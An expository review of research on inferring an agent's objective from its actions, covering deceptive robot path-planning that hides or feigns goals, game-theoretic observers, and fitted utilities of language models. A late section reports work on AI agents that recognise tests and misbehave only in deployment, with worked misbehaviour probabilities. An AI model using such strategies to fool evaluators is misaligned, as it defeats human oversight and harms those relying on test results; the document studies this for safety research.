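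| Demonstrator | Observer expects |
|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Teaching |
| Pedagogic | Literal behaviour |
| Literal | Literal behaviour |
| Literal | Teaching |

The proof has three steps. When the demonstrator is pedagogic, no observer does better than one who expects teaching. When the observer is literal, a pedagogic demonstrator does at least as well as a literal one, since otherwise it wouldn't be teaching successfully. When the demonstrator is literal, no observer does better than a literal one. The proof holds whichever of the two is the robot, but it requires the observer to respond as well as possible to the demonstrator it expects, which a program may do but a human often won't.

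They also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while the others knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that the learner's points would be added to their own as a bonus. As the theorem predicts, an observer that expected teaching made significantly worse inferences about the first group than a literal observer made about the second. More surprisingly, the literal observer did slightly better than the one expecting teaching even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't significant.

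One reason is that people taught inconsistently. The pedagogic model was a better description than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the observer who expected teaching fell to 90 per cent, while the literal observer's accuracy hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because 90 per cent was still higher than the literal observer's accuracy. Milli and Dragan suspect that people also depart from the pedagogic model in ways nobody has identified.

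An observer who doesn't know whether a cooperative robot is teaching has good reason to take its actions literally, but this reason depends on the two sharing a payoff. A robot trying to conceal its objective gains when a literal observer infers the wrong one, so it can exploit the assumption that is safest with a cooperative robot.

### Hiding a goal and feigning another

Liu and colleagues borrow a distinction between two kinds of deception from the military theorists Bell and Whaley. A robot *hides* its goal if its actions fit several goals about equally well, so that the observer remains unsure. It *feigns* a goal if its actions fit a false goal better than the true one, so that the observer becomes confident of the wrong goal. Research on both has mostly used small path-planning problems in which the observer knows the possible destinations.

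The table applies Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for the observer's beliefs to three routes that the robot in the hall could take to B.

| What the robot does | Route | Total steps | Probability of B after four steps | Steps left once B stays the likelier goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows its goal | 2 right, 4 ahead | 6 | 0.98 | 6 |
| Hides its goal | 4 ahead, 2 right | 6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Feigns A | 1 left, 4 ahead, 3 right | 8 | 0.12 | 2 |

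The robot that hides its goal takes a route as short as any other, and an observer who saw the whole route could not call it deceptive. The feint adds two steps. Going a second square to the left would add two more and lower the probability of B to 0.02.

The last column uses an idea from *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017). A step is deceptive if the observer still considers some false goal at least as likely as the true one, and the *last deceptive point* is the position after which no step is deceptive. The less of the path that remains after this point, the better the path conceals its destination. In the hall, hiding and feigning both keep the observer from favouring B until the robot is two steps away from it. Feigning does no better by this measure, although it makes the observer wrong until then, rather than unsure.

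In the corridor, the feint does not help the robot by this measure. The last deceptive point is position 0 whether or not the robot first goes left, because it has to come back through 0 and then walk six steps that fit only B. The feint helps only if the observer has to act early, as the guard does.

### Planning a deceptive route

Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, model the observer using a prior over the goals, a cost for each action, and an *efficiency parameter* α. The observer expects the robot to keep its costs low but act somewhat randomly, as in the causal entropy model. Despite its name, α is larger when the observer expects less efficiency, so it corresponds to 1/β. Under this model, the observer's belief depends only on where the robot started and where it is now, so the robot can compute in advance what the observer will believe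 at every position.

The robot pays a penalty at each position until it arrives. For feigning, the penalty is

1 + P(true goal) − P(likeliest false goal),

and for hiding, it is the sum of the differences in probability between all pairs of goals. The robot minimises its expected total penalty on the condition that it reaches the true goal with the highest possible probability. Savas and colleagues solve this by linear programming, which finds the best policy overall even when actions have random results. A discount on the penalties at positions far from the start makes longer deceptive routes more attractive.

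Their method would not produce the feint in the corridor, because the penalties add up. Every route to B passes through positions 0 to 5, so a detour to the left only adds more penalties, however small. Their robot deceives only where the map has another route to the goal.

The robot also deceives only if it has time for a detour. On a map of Manhattan with realistic travel times, Savas and colleagues required the robot to reach its goal within a time limit with a probability of at least 0.8. It took a shortest route when the limit was 30 minutes, but when the limit was 40 minutes it first crossed to the other side of the road network, towards the false goal.

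Liu and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't need a model of the environment. Their robot first learns the action values for its true objective and for each false one, which it can do by trial and error. To estimate what an observer would believe about each candidate objective, it adds up how far each of its past actions fell short of the best one under that objective, then applies the Boltzmann formula to the totals.

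Researchers tried two ways of hiding a robot's goal from its observer. In the *ambiguity* method, the robot considers only actions that bring it closer to its true goal, and picks the one that leaves the observer most unsure. It drops a false goal from the calculation once moving towards that goal no longer makes sense, because otherwise it zigzags to keep every goal plausible. In the *irrationality* method, the robot gives some weight to actions that make little progress towards any goal, so that its path fits all of them badly.

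### Why a confident observer is cheaper to mislead

The corridor shows how the price of a feint depends on the observer's behavioural model. Each step to the left costs the robot 2 units of reward and multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(2β). As long as its path is efficient for the false goal, therefore,

odds of the false goal = exp(β × the reward that the robot has given up).

With β = 1, the robot has to give up 6 to bring the odds to 403 to 1. An observer with β = 3 reaches the same odds after a single step, for which the robot gives up 2. With β = 0.3, the odds are still only 20 to 1 after the robot has walked to −5, one step short of A, and given up 10. An observer with β = 0 always keeps the prior, so the robot can't mislead it.

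An observer with a high β assumes that a robot would hardly ever give up reward. This makes an honest robot's steps very informative, but a strategic robot can exploit the same sensitivity. A low β offers protection, but it also makes the observer learn slowly from honest robots. After three honest steps towards A, an observer with β = 0.3 gives odds of only 6 to 1 in favour of A.

Savas and colleagues found the same pattern in a small maze where each step cost 10. When α was 1 or less, the observer expected the robot to be highly efficient, so the robot only had to avoid the squares that an efficient robot heading for the true goal might visit. At higher values of α, it had to move closer to the false goal to mislead the observer. Once α reached 20, which corresponds to β = 0.5 in a maze where each step costs 1, the robot stopped trying to mislead the observer and took a shortest path.

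These calculations assume that the robot knows the observer's behavioural model. Savas and colleagues assume that it knows both the costs and α, and leave the effect of errors to future work. Such errors could matter a good deal, because Baker and colleagues found that people judging a current goal often allow for the possibility that it has changed. When the robot reaches −3, an observer who allows a one-in-ten chance of a change of goal before each new step gives B a probability of 0.02, and so is misled almost as badly as a literal observer who assumes a fixed goal. After one step back towards B, the first observer considers the two goals about equally likely, while the literal observer still gives B only 0.02. A robot that planned for the literal observer but faced the other would expect its feint to last longer than it does.

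### Do these methods deceive people?

Savas and colleagues tested feigned goals on people recruited online. They did not test hiding the goal because, they report, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa had already found in *Deceptive Robot Motion* (2015) that exaggerated motion towards a false goal was more deceptive than ambiguous motion.

In the first study, 320 people each saw the first 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of a path through a 9-by-9 maze with two goals, and said where they thought the agent was going. The paths came from four methods: the linear program, a method by Masters and Sardina that visits the false goal before the true one, a method by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa that improves a path by small adjustments, and a shortest path. The linear program's paths produced ten times as many wrong answers as the shortest path and twice as many as the path improved by small adjustments, and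 people still tended to get the goal wrong halfway along them. Visiting the false goal first worked about as well in this maze, so a simple method can be enough.

The second study, with 240 people, used a maze with four goals. Masters and Sardina's method picks the false goal nearest to the true one. In this maze, that made its path the same as the shortest path, so it deceived few people. The linear program did significantly better. On people's first guesses, it did no better than the method that makes small adjustments, but it had a clear advantage when people could name two goals. With the other methods, many people who guessed wrong at first named the true goal second.

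Liu and colleagues first tested hiding against a program that watched robots on 40 grid maps and ten maps from the game Pac-Man. At each stage, they subtracted the probability the program gave the true goal from the probability it gave the most likely false goal. The average difference was −0.24 for an honest robot, −0.16 for the ambiguity method, and −0.13 and −0.009 for two settings of the irrationality method. The program therefore still gave the true goal a higher probability on average, but only barely with the stronger irrationality setting. That setting also made some paths more than four times as long as the honest one. The ambiguity method's paths were shorter than those of either irrationality setting.

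They then showed partial paths to 69 people, after warning them that the robot might be hiding its destination. People who had seen a quarter of the path guessed the goal little better than chance, even when the robot was honest. When they had seen more, they identified the honest robot's goal more reliably overall than the deceptive robots' goals. The exception was the ambiguity method on maps with three possible goals, where people who had seen three quarters of the path did slightly better than with the honest robot. Deception was easier with five possible goals than with three.

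The warned participants also trusted the honest robot too little. Early in its path, they gave a false goal a higher probability, on average, than the true one, which the program never did. Liu and colleagues think that people suspected a feint. The warning may not be the whole explanation, because there was no unwarned group for comparison and people also judge efficient routes less exactly than a program does.

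In the experiments, people often misjudged a robot's destination when the robot planned to mislead them. The results provide little evidence of how well a robot could conceal a complicated objective, because all the participants knew the possible destinations, could see the whole map and had little to lose by guessing wrong.

### An observer that learns from repeated encounters

A robot that repeatedly deceives the same observer gives that observer a chance to learn. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated 400 consecutive encounters on grids with five possible goals. The observer was a neural network first trained on non-deceptive shortest paths. In each encounter, it saw roughly the first half of the robot's path and assigned a probability to each goal. It was then trained on the whole path and the true goal before the next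 encounter.

This observer does not need to assume anything about how well the robot chooses. It learns directly which early movements go with which goals, and if robots bound for B regularly start by heading for A, it can learn that too.

Liu and colleagues' ambiguity method worked well at first, because the observer had seen only honest behaviour. But the method produces much the same path every time, so the observer soon learned to recognise the true goal early in the path. A robot that adjusted its policy after every encounter also became less effective, because each adjustment responded to an earlier version of the observer, which had since improved.

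Cao and colleagues' method makes the same adjustment after each encounter. Every two encounters, it also changes the policy from which the adjustments start, so that they work better against an observer that keeps learning. Throughout the 400 encounters, the observer assigned the robot's true goal a lower probability under this method than under any other, though the robot's paths were slightly longer. In another test, simulated pirates chased the robot towards whichever goal the observer rated most likely. They caught robots using every method more often as the observer gained experience, but caught those using this method least often.

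Cao and colleagues attribute the robot's advantage to anticipating how the observer will learn. Their implementation leaves out some second-order terms to save computing time, so anticipation may not be the cause. The robot's routes also became much more varied, which alone would make it harder for an observer to learn a pattern. After every encounter, the robot also saw the probability that the observer had given to each goal, which helped it considerably. A real observer would seldom reveal these probabilities, though it would also seldom learn the robot's true goal as promptly as this one did.

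The corridor suggests that such learning can remove an observer's false confidence but leave it uncertain. Suppose that half of all robots are bound for each goal, and that all of them start by taking three steps to the left. An observer who has learned this gives B a probability of one half at −3, rather than 0.0025. The lower figure came from assuming that robots don't waste steps. The observer remains uncertain however many encounters it has seen, because robots bound for A and robots bound for B begin in the same way. Those bound for B can keep doing this as long as it is worth six extra steps to them, which depends on what the observer does with its uncertainty.

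## What can an observer learn if it expects to be misled?

An observer who expects to be misled can learn from an action only if a robot with a different objective would be worse off copying it. That depends on what the robot would gain by misleading the observer, which in turn depends on what the observer would do with the wrong conclusion.

This makes the behavioural model circular. The observer still needs the probabilities P(left | A) and P(left | B) to apply Bayes' rule, but a strategic robot sets them by anticipating the observer's reaction, which itself depends on them. Game theorists handle this by looking for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. The observer then uses the robot's equilibrium strategy as its behavioural model.

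In a *separating* equilibrium, robots with different objectives act differently, so their actions reveal their objectives. In a *pooling* equilibrium, they all act alike, or randomise in the same way, so the observer's belief stays at the prior.

### A guarding game in the corridor

Suppose the corridor robot is bound for A or B with equal probability. It either walks straight to its goal or feints by taking its first three steps in the wrong direction. After three steps the observer picks one goal to guard, trying to match the robot's. The robot gains V if its goal is unguarded, and loses 1 per step either way. As before, a feint takes twelve steps instead of six, so the robot loses 6 more than it would by walking straight.

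A feint can gain the robot at most V, the value of having its goal left unguarded rather than guarded. If V is below 6, a feint is never worthwhile, whatever the observer does. Every robot then walks straight to its goal, its first three steps reveal which goal that is, and the observer always guards the right one.

If V is above 6, this equilibrium breaks down, because a robot facing an observer who always guards the apparent goal would gain by feinting. Universal feinting isn't stable either, since the observer would then guard the opposite goal. Let q be the probability that the observer guards the apparent goal. The robot expects (1 − q)V − 6 from walking straight and qV − 12 from feinting, and these are equal when

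q = 1/2 + 3/V.

The observer is willing to randomise only if both goals are equally likely after three steps. Each type of robot therefore has to feint half the time, so the observer learns nothing about the goal from those steps.

| V | Robots that feint | Observer guards the apparent goal | Observer guards the right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | Always | Always |
| 8 | Half | 88% of the time | Half the time |
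| 12 | Half | 75% of the time | Half the time |
| 60 | Half | 55% of the time | Half the time |

The observer favours the apparent goal even though it learns nothing from the steps. If it guarded each goal half the time, robots would gain nothing by feinting and would walk straight, and the observer would then want to guard the apparent goal every time. When V is above 6, the game also has asymmetric equilibria, including one in which every robot starts by walking left, but the observer learns nothing in those either.

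A literal observer does much worse. With V = 12, a robot that knows its observer is literal always feints. After three steps the observer is almost certain of the wrong goal, so it guards that goal every time.

The observer can do better than the equilibrium if it can commit to a strategy in advance. Suppose it publishes a program that guards the apparent goal with probability 0.74, and the robot knows that nobody can change the program. With V = 12, the robot expects a payoff of −2.88 from walking straight and −3.12 from feinting, so it walks straight. The observer now guards the right goal 74 per cent of the time instead of 50. After three steps it also knows the robot's goal for certain, but it must still leave that goal unguarded about one time in four, because the robot would have feinted if it had expected the observer to act fully on what it learned.

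All this assumes that the observer knows V. Suppose V is 4 for 60 per cent of robots and 12 for the rest, and the observer can't tell them apart. The robots with V = 4 walk straight to their goal and the others feint, so the apparent goal is correct 60 per cent of the time. The steps are then weak evidence of a robot's goal, and how weak depends on how many robots have enough at stake to feint.

### The same problem on a map

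*Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the observer acts throughout. An attacker travels along a network towards one of two goals. The observer is a defender who receives one unit of resources for every unit of travel time and permanently commits it to one of the goals. The attacker tries to minimise the resources committed to its true goal.

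In their equilibrium, the defender first picks the goal with the higher prior, or either one if the priors are equal. When the attacker moves closer to that goal than it has ever been, the defender puts resources there, and otherwise it puts them on the other goal. If a move is only partly progress, the defender randomises in proportion. The defender needs no belief about the attacker's intentions beyond the prior.

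In the hall from the previous section, each goal is four squares ahead and two to the side. Suppose the priors are equal and the defender applies the rule to A. A robot bound for B does best to walk four squares ahead, which draws four units to A, and then turn right, which brings two units to B. A robot bound for A faces six units at A by any route that avoids B, so it may as well start the same way. The defender can't tell the two apart until they turn, and it sends an average of four units to the true goal. If the defender instead ignored the robot's movements and tossed a coin for each unit, a robot taking a shortest route would face only three on average.

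On this map, the robots hide their goals and have no reason to pretend to have other goals, because hiding adds no steps. On other maps, the attacker chooses at random between shortest paths and longer ones. Rostobaya and colleagues find that the right amount of deception depends on the map and the attacker's position.

### Using knowledge without giving it away

When the robot and the observer interact repeatedly, the robot has to consider that using its knowledge now may reveal it to the observer. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, describe this as a trade-off between a short-term gain and a long-term informational advantage. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of this trade-off in the 1960s. In their model, one player knows the payoffs and the other knows only how likely each set of payoffs is. The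 players have opposite interests, play the same game repeatedly, and see each other's moves.

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives small examples that can be retold as a story about doors. A prize lies behind one of two doors with equal probability, and only the robot knows which. In each round the robot tries a door while a guard watches one. The robot scores 1 if it tries the prize door while the guard watches the other. In a single round the robot should try the prize door, and it will score 1/2 on average against a guard who has to guess. Over many rounds this fails, because the guard sees which door the robot tries first and watches it from then on. The robot does better if it ignores what it knows and tries a door at random in every round. It picks the prize door half the time and finds it unwatched half of those times, so it averages 1/4, which is the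 most any strategy can guarantee in the long run.

Suppose instead that one of the doors has an alarm and there is no prize. The robot loses 1 if it tries the alarmed door while the guard is watching that door, and otherwise scores 0. It should use its knowledge fully and try the safe door every time. The guard can work out after one round which door has the alarm, but cannot use this information. A robot that ignored its knowledge would lose 1/4 per round.

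Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both cases. Let p be the probability that the guard gives to the first door, and let u(p) be the average score the robot can secure without using its knowledge. In the prize game u(p) = p(1 − p), and in the alarm game u(p) = −p(1 − p). The *value* of the repeated game is the long-run average score that the robot can secure and that the guard can hold it to. The theorem shows that this value is the *concave envelope* of u, which is the lowest curve that never bends upwards and is never below u. The graph for the prize game is a hump, so the envelope is the graph itself and the value at p = 1/2 is 1/4. The graph for the alarm game is a valley, so the envelope is a straight line at 0.

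Where the string lies above the graph, the robot gains by revealing some of what it knows. If its moves depend on its knowledge, they shift the observer's belief from p to new values whose average is p, and the robot can secure the average of u at those values. In another of Renault's examples, the robot averages 0 whether it uses its knowledge fully or not at all. Its best plan is to choose one of two moves at the start and repeat it for ever, picking the first move with probability 3/4 in one state and 1/4 in the other. The observer's belief then moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4 and stays there, and the robot averages 1.

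The robot can't improve on the envelope for long, because the observer's belief can't keep changing. On average the observer's next belief equals its present one, and probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so the total change is limited. Once the belief has settled, the robot is in effect no longer using its knowledge. In the prize game, Renault's bound on the extra score per round is 1/√T over T rounds, which is 0.1 for 100 rounds and 0.01 for 10,000.

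The guard can compute its belief about where the prize is only if it knows the robot's strategy, so a plan that works against every robot can't depend on that belief. Instead, the guard can keep two running averages: what the robot would have scored if the prize were behind the first door, and what it would have scored if the prize were behind the second. A theorem by David Blackwell implies that the guard can choose where to stand so that neither average stays above 1/4, which limits the robot to the value of the game.

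This method needs a score for every round. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, consider payoffs that depend on long-run behaviour in other ways, such as whether successes come often enough. The most the robot can guarantee is still the concave envelope, and it needs to reveal information only once, at the start. But in their proof the observer's reply depends on its belief, so the observer has to know the robot's strategy, and there may be no single plan that protects it against every strategy the robot might use. The theory also assumes that the robot knows what the observer believes. Sorin and Zamir (1985), in *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides*, show that without this assumption the game need not have a value.

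### Inferring the objective of an opponent

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies these ideas to IRL. An attacker and a defender act at the same time in a series of states. The attacker's reward depends on the state, both actions, the next state, and an intent θ that only the attacker knows. The defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's. The defender knows how likely each intent is, and both players see the states and each other's actions. Neither sees any rewards during play, so the defender can't infer the intent from its losses.

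If the belief in intent θ is b(θ) and the attacker takes action a in state s, the new belief is

b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ π(a | s, θ′) b(θ′).

This is Bayes' rule, using the attacker's strategy π in place of the Boltzmann formula that a literal observer would use. The attacker knows π, so it can work out what a defender who also knew π would believe after each action, and plan how much to reveal. The actual defender can't do this update because it doesn't know π.

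Zhang and colleagues get round this with an auxiliary game called the *dual game*. In it, the attacker chooses its own intent, instead of being assigned one at random, and collects a bonus that depends on the choice. The defender keeps a list of bonuses, one for each intent, and updates it using only the attacker's actions and the resulting states. An equilibrium strategy for the defender in the dual game is also an equilibrium strategy in the original game. Like the guard's two running averages, the list guides the defender without requiring a probability for any intent.

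They tested approximate solutions on random models of computer networks, in which every successful intrusion makes further ones possible. The attacker had one of ten intents, and the defender chose which intrusions to block. Attackers earned less on average against this defender than against one that inferred an intent from earlier attacks and treated it as certain.

The comparison shows that a defender gains by learning during the encounter, but not how much it gains by expecting concealment. The earlier attackers generally had a different intent, so the rival defender started with a wrong belief and could not correct it. A fairer rival would have been a literal observer that kept updating its belief.

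An example in the paper shows why the difference matters. A thief commits two robberies, each time choosing between a museum and a gallery, while a guard stands in one of them. The museum is worth 2/3 to the thief and the gallery 1/3, and the thief gets half as much from a place with the guard in it. A guard who relies on old records showing the opposite preference stands in the gallery both times, so the thief takes 2/3 each time, or 4/3 in total. A guard with no such records tosses a coin the first time, sees the thief go to the museum, and stands there the second time. The thief then expects 1/2 from the first robbery and 1/3 from the second, or 5/6 in total.

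However, this guard assumes that the first robbery shows what the thief prefers. If the thief starts at the gallery, it expects to take 1/4 there, and the guard concludes that it prefers the gallery. The thief then takes 2/3 from the unguarded museum, for a total of 11/12. The thief gains by misleading the guard, so the guard's inference isn't safe, although the guard still loses less than it would by trusting the records.

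Zhang and colleagues explain their result by noting that an attacker must eventually reveal its true objective by pursuing it. *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019) reports simulations consistent with this explanation. An evader concealed which target it was heading for, but the pursuer's Bayesian learning largely removed the effect of manipulating the pursuer's initial belief. Late revelation helps only an observer who can still act on it, and in the guarding game the observer has already chosen where to stand by then.

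### When both sides share the reward

The update formula is the same when the two sides cooperate, but the incentives are reversed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Here the robot observes the person, who benefits whenever the robot's inference improves.

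In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Acting alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. Making one of each is worth only 1, but it lets the robot infer that the two are almost equally valuable. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, so the person gains 4.1 by giving up 0.02.

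A literal observer would also misread this choice. Someone acting alone makes one of each item only if the two are worth exactly the same, but in the equilibrium the person does so whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). The observer's mistake would be small because the person chose the action to be informative.

Shared rewards also make the game easier to solve. One planner could in principle choose both players' strategies in advance, which turns the game into a planning problem for a single agent that can't see part of the state. The robot then only has to track the current state and its belief about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that real partners can't coordinate so perfectly. Opponents couldn't rely on a joint plan at all, because the attacker would abandon any plan that harmed it by revealing its intent.

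If the observer in the corridor were there to unlock the robot's goal, a feint would cost 6 and gain nothing, however large V was, so the observer could trust the first three steps. To interpret those steps, the observer has to know whether its success would help the robot, and the steps don't show that.

### Which rewards can an observer recover in a strategic game?

So far the observer has known the payoffs of every type of robot and has had to infer only which type it faces. If it must infer the payoffs too, it may learn little about them from equilibrium behaviour. In the guarding game, a robot with V = 7 and a robot with V = 700 both feint half the time. V affects how often the observer guards the apparent goal, so someone who studied only the robot's movements would learn only that V is at least 6.

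A game may also have several equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi, in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), use the example of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can either catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. If both hunt the stag, an observer can infer that neither would gain by being the only one to switch, but not what they would get if both hunted hares, or whether that would also be an equilibrium. Adding a suitable bonus for randomness to each player's reward, as in the causal entropy model, leaves the game with only one equilibrium, so there is no longer any ambiguity about which one the players have chosen.

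Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, ask when an observer can learn enough about another player's reward to choose its own strategy well. In their setting, a leader commits to a strategy, like the observer who publishes its guarding program, and a follower replies according to the Boltzmann model. The follower's choices reveal only its average rewards against the leader's current strategy.

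Suppose a ranger patrols a northern and a southern site with equal probability, and a poacher with β = 1 values the northern site by 1 more than the southern. The poacher goes north 73 per cent of the time, whether he would lose 0 or 10 by meeting the ranger, because the risk is the same at both sites. The ranger therefore can't learn the size of that loss by watching, even for years. If the ranger moves all patrols to the north, a poacher who would lose nothing still goes there 73 per cent of the time, while one who would lose 10 goes there about once in 8,000 trips.

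Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no single fixed strategy lets the leader learn enough, even from unlimited data. They give a method that repeatedly chooses the strategy whose replies should be most informative. After an initial exploration phase, the leader's loss from what it still doesn't know shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. They prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method roughly matched or beat every alternative, including some that observed players already in equilibrium.

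These results rest on the assumption that the follower replies to each strategy as if nobody were learning from the reply. That assumption is least plausible where the stakes are highest. A poacher who realised that the ranger was experimenting could avoid the northern site during the experiments and return afterwards. The method would then wrongly infer that the poacher fears patrols.

### Making feints expensive

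An observer can sometimes make a robot lose more by feinting than it gains. In the corridor, a robot loses 2k by feinting for k steps. An observer that can wait five steps before choosing a goal raises this loss from 6 to 10, and can then infer the goal of any robot with V below 10 from its steps. It can't wait for the sixth step, because an honest robot will have arrived by then. Moving the goals further apart would allow a longer wait, and keeping less at each goal would lower V. Penalising every step would also work, but a penalty that raised the loss from a feint from 6 to 15 would add the same amount to the loss from an honest trip.

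Tests are harder to arrange because a robot may give up very little by behaving well during a short one. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) give the example of diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode until it was over. If robots can recognise a test and care only about what happens after it, they will all pass whatever their objectives. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which the test result doesn't reveal a robot's objective.

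The test becomes informative if the robot can't tell it from real use. In an example by Kovařík and colleagues, a company runs a software agent on 1,000 tests, deploys it for 10,000 tasks if it never misbehaves, and otherwise discards it. The agent has no memory of earlier tasks, so it must misbehave with the same probability on every test and task. Suppose it gains 1 from each misdeed after deployment and nothing from honest work. It then does best by misbehaving with a probability of about one in 1,000. This gives it a 37 per cent chance of passing, after which it misbehaves about ten times. The company therefore catches most such agents, and those it misses do limited harm.

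If honest work after deployment is worth even a thousandth as much to the agent as a misdeed, the formula puts the agent's best probability of misbehaving at zero. The agent then never misbehaves, in the tests or afterwards, and the company can't distinguish it from one that wants to do honest work. It behaves well only because misbehaving could end its deployment, and only as long as it can't tell tests from real use.

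Kovařík and colleagues also consider an agent that occasionally sees an unmistakable sign of real use. Suppose one deployed task in 1,000 carries such a sign, no test does, and honest work is again worth nothing to the agent. Its best plan is to behave well until it sees a sign. It passes every test and then misbehaves about ten times in 10,000 deployed tasks, and more tests won't expose it. More tests also won't expose an agent whose misdeeds look like honest work, so the company can't penalise them.

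## Do these inferences hold for language models?

An observer can ask a language model what it prefers, which is impossible with a robot in a corridor. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that a single ranking explained most of the answers, especially those of the larger models. This consistency doesn't establish that the models pursue the outcomes they rank highly, and a later experiment suggests that they don't, at least when they are writing.

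### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Each question described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so a program picked the ones likely to be most informative.

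They then estimated a *utility* for each outcome, which is the economists' term for a number that measures how much somebody prefers it. Their *Thurstonian* model assumes that the utility of outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. It therefore chooses x over y with probability

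Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, this probability is 0.84.

The Boltzmann model follows from the same assumption if the variation has a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. With β = 1.7 and a difference of 1, it gives 0.85, so the two models are hard to tell apart in practice. The Thurstonian model is more flexible because each outcome has its own variance, so it can represent a language model whose choices are steady for some outcomes and erratic for others. Like β and the rewards, the utilities have no fixed scale, so multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten changes none of the probabilities.

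The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its possible results in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

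The most striking results were exchange rates. For each kind of good, such as lives saved in a particular country, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the quantity, and worked out how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

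Exchange rates like these can exaggerate a weak preference. Suppose two countries have the same a, but b is 0.69 higher for the second. If a = 1, one life in the second country is worth two in the first. If a = 0.3, it is worth ten, even though the difference in utility between saving equal numbers of people in the two countries is still 0.69. When a is low, the model's answers hardly depend on how many people are saved, so it takes many extra lives to offset a slight preference between countries.

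### Do preferred outcomes make a model work harder?

If the fitted utility is an objective, it should affect more than the answers to questions about outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when good work would bring about an outcome they prefer. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices that seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, made between outcomes. The outcomes were policies, or numbers of lives saved among people of different religions, people of different nationalities and animals of different species. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and type of outcome.

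Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won. One version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three language models, which were not shown the promises, judged which piece was better in each of 8,400 such pairs, and the majority decided.

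Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons with the same tasks to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the judges preferred the piece written under the first condition in each comparison, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
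| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" against "a skilled essayist" (or translator, and so on) | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the instruction to try hard improved the work in 25 of them. The instruction also lengthened the incident reports by an average of 66 words, compared with less than two for the preferred outcome.

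A plain instruction improved the models' work, so they hadn't been doing their best. This rules out one explanation for equally good work in both versions, which is that the models wanted the outcomes but did their best either way because effort was no burden and they preferred even the low-ranked outcome to no outcome. Zhou and Ackerman also found that the win rate didn't rise with the difference in utility between the two outcomes, and that letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

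This is good evidence that the fitted utilities don't motivate these models the way a wage or a good cause motivates a person. It is weaker evidence that the models have no objective that includes the outcomes. A model may not believe that a sponsor will save 1,000 people because of an essay, and an observer can't infer an objective from effort without knowing what the agent believes its effort will achieve. Promises of harmful outcomes did make the work worse, so the models were not ignoring the promises. However, training to avoid assisting with harm could produce that reaction whether or not the model believed the sponsor.

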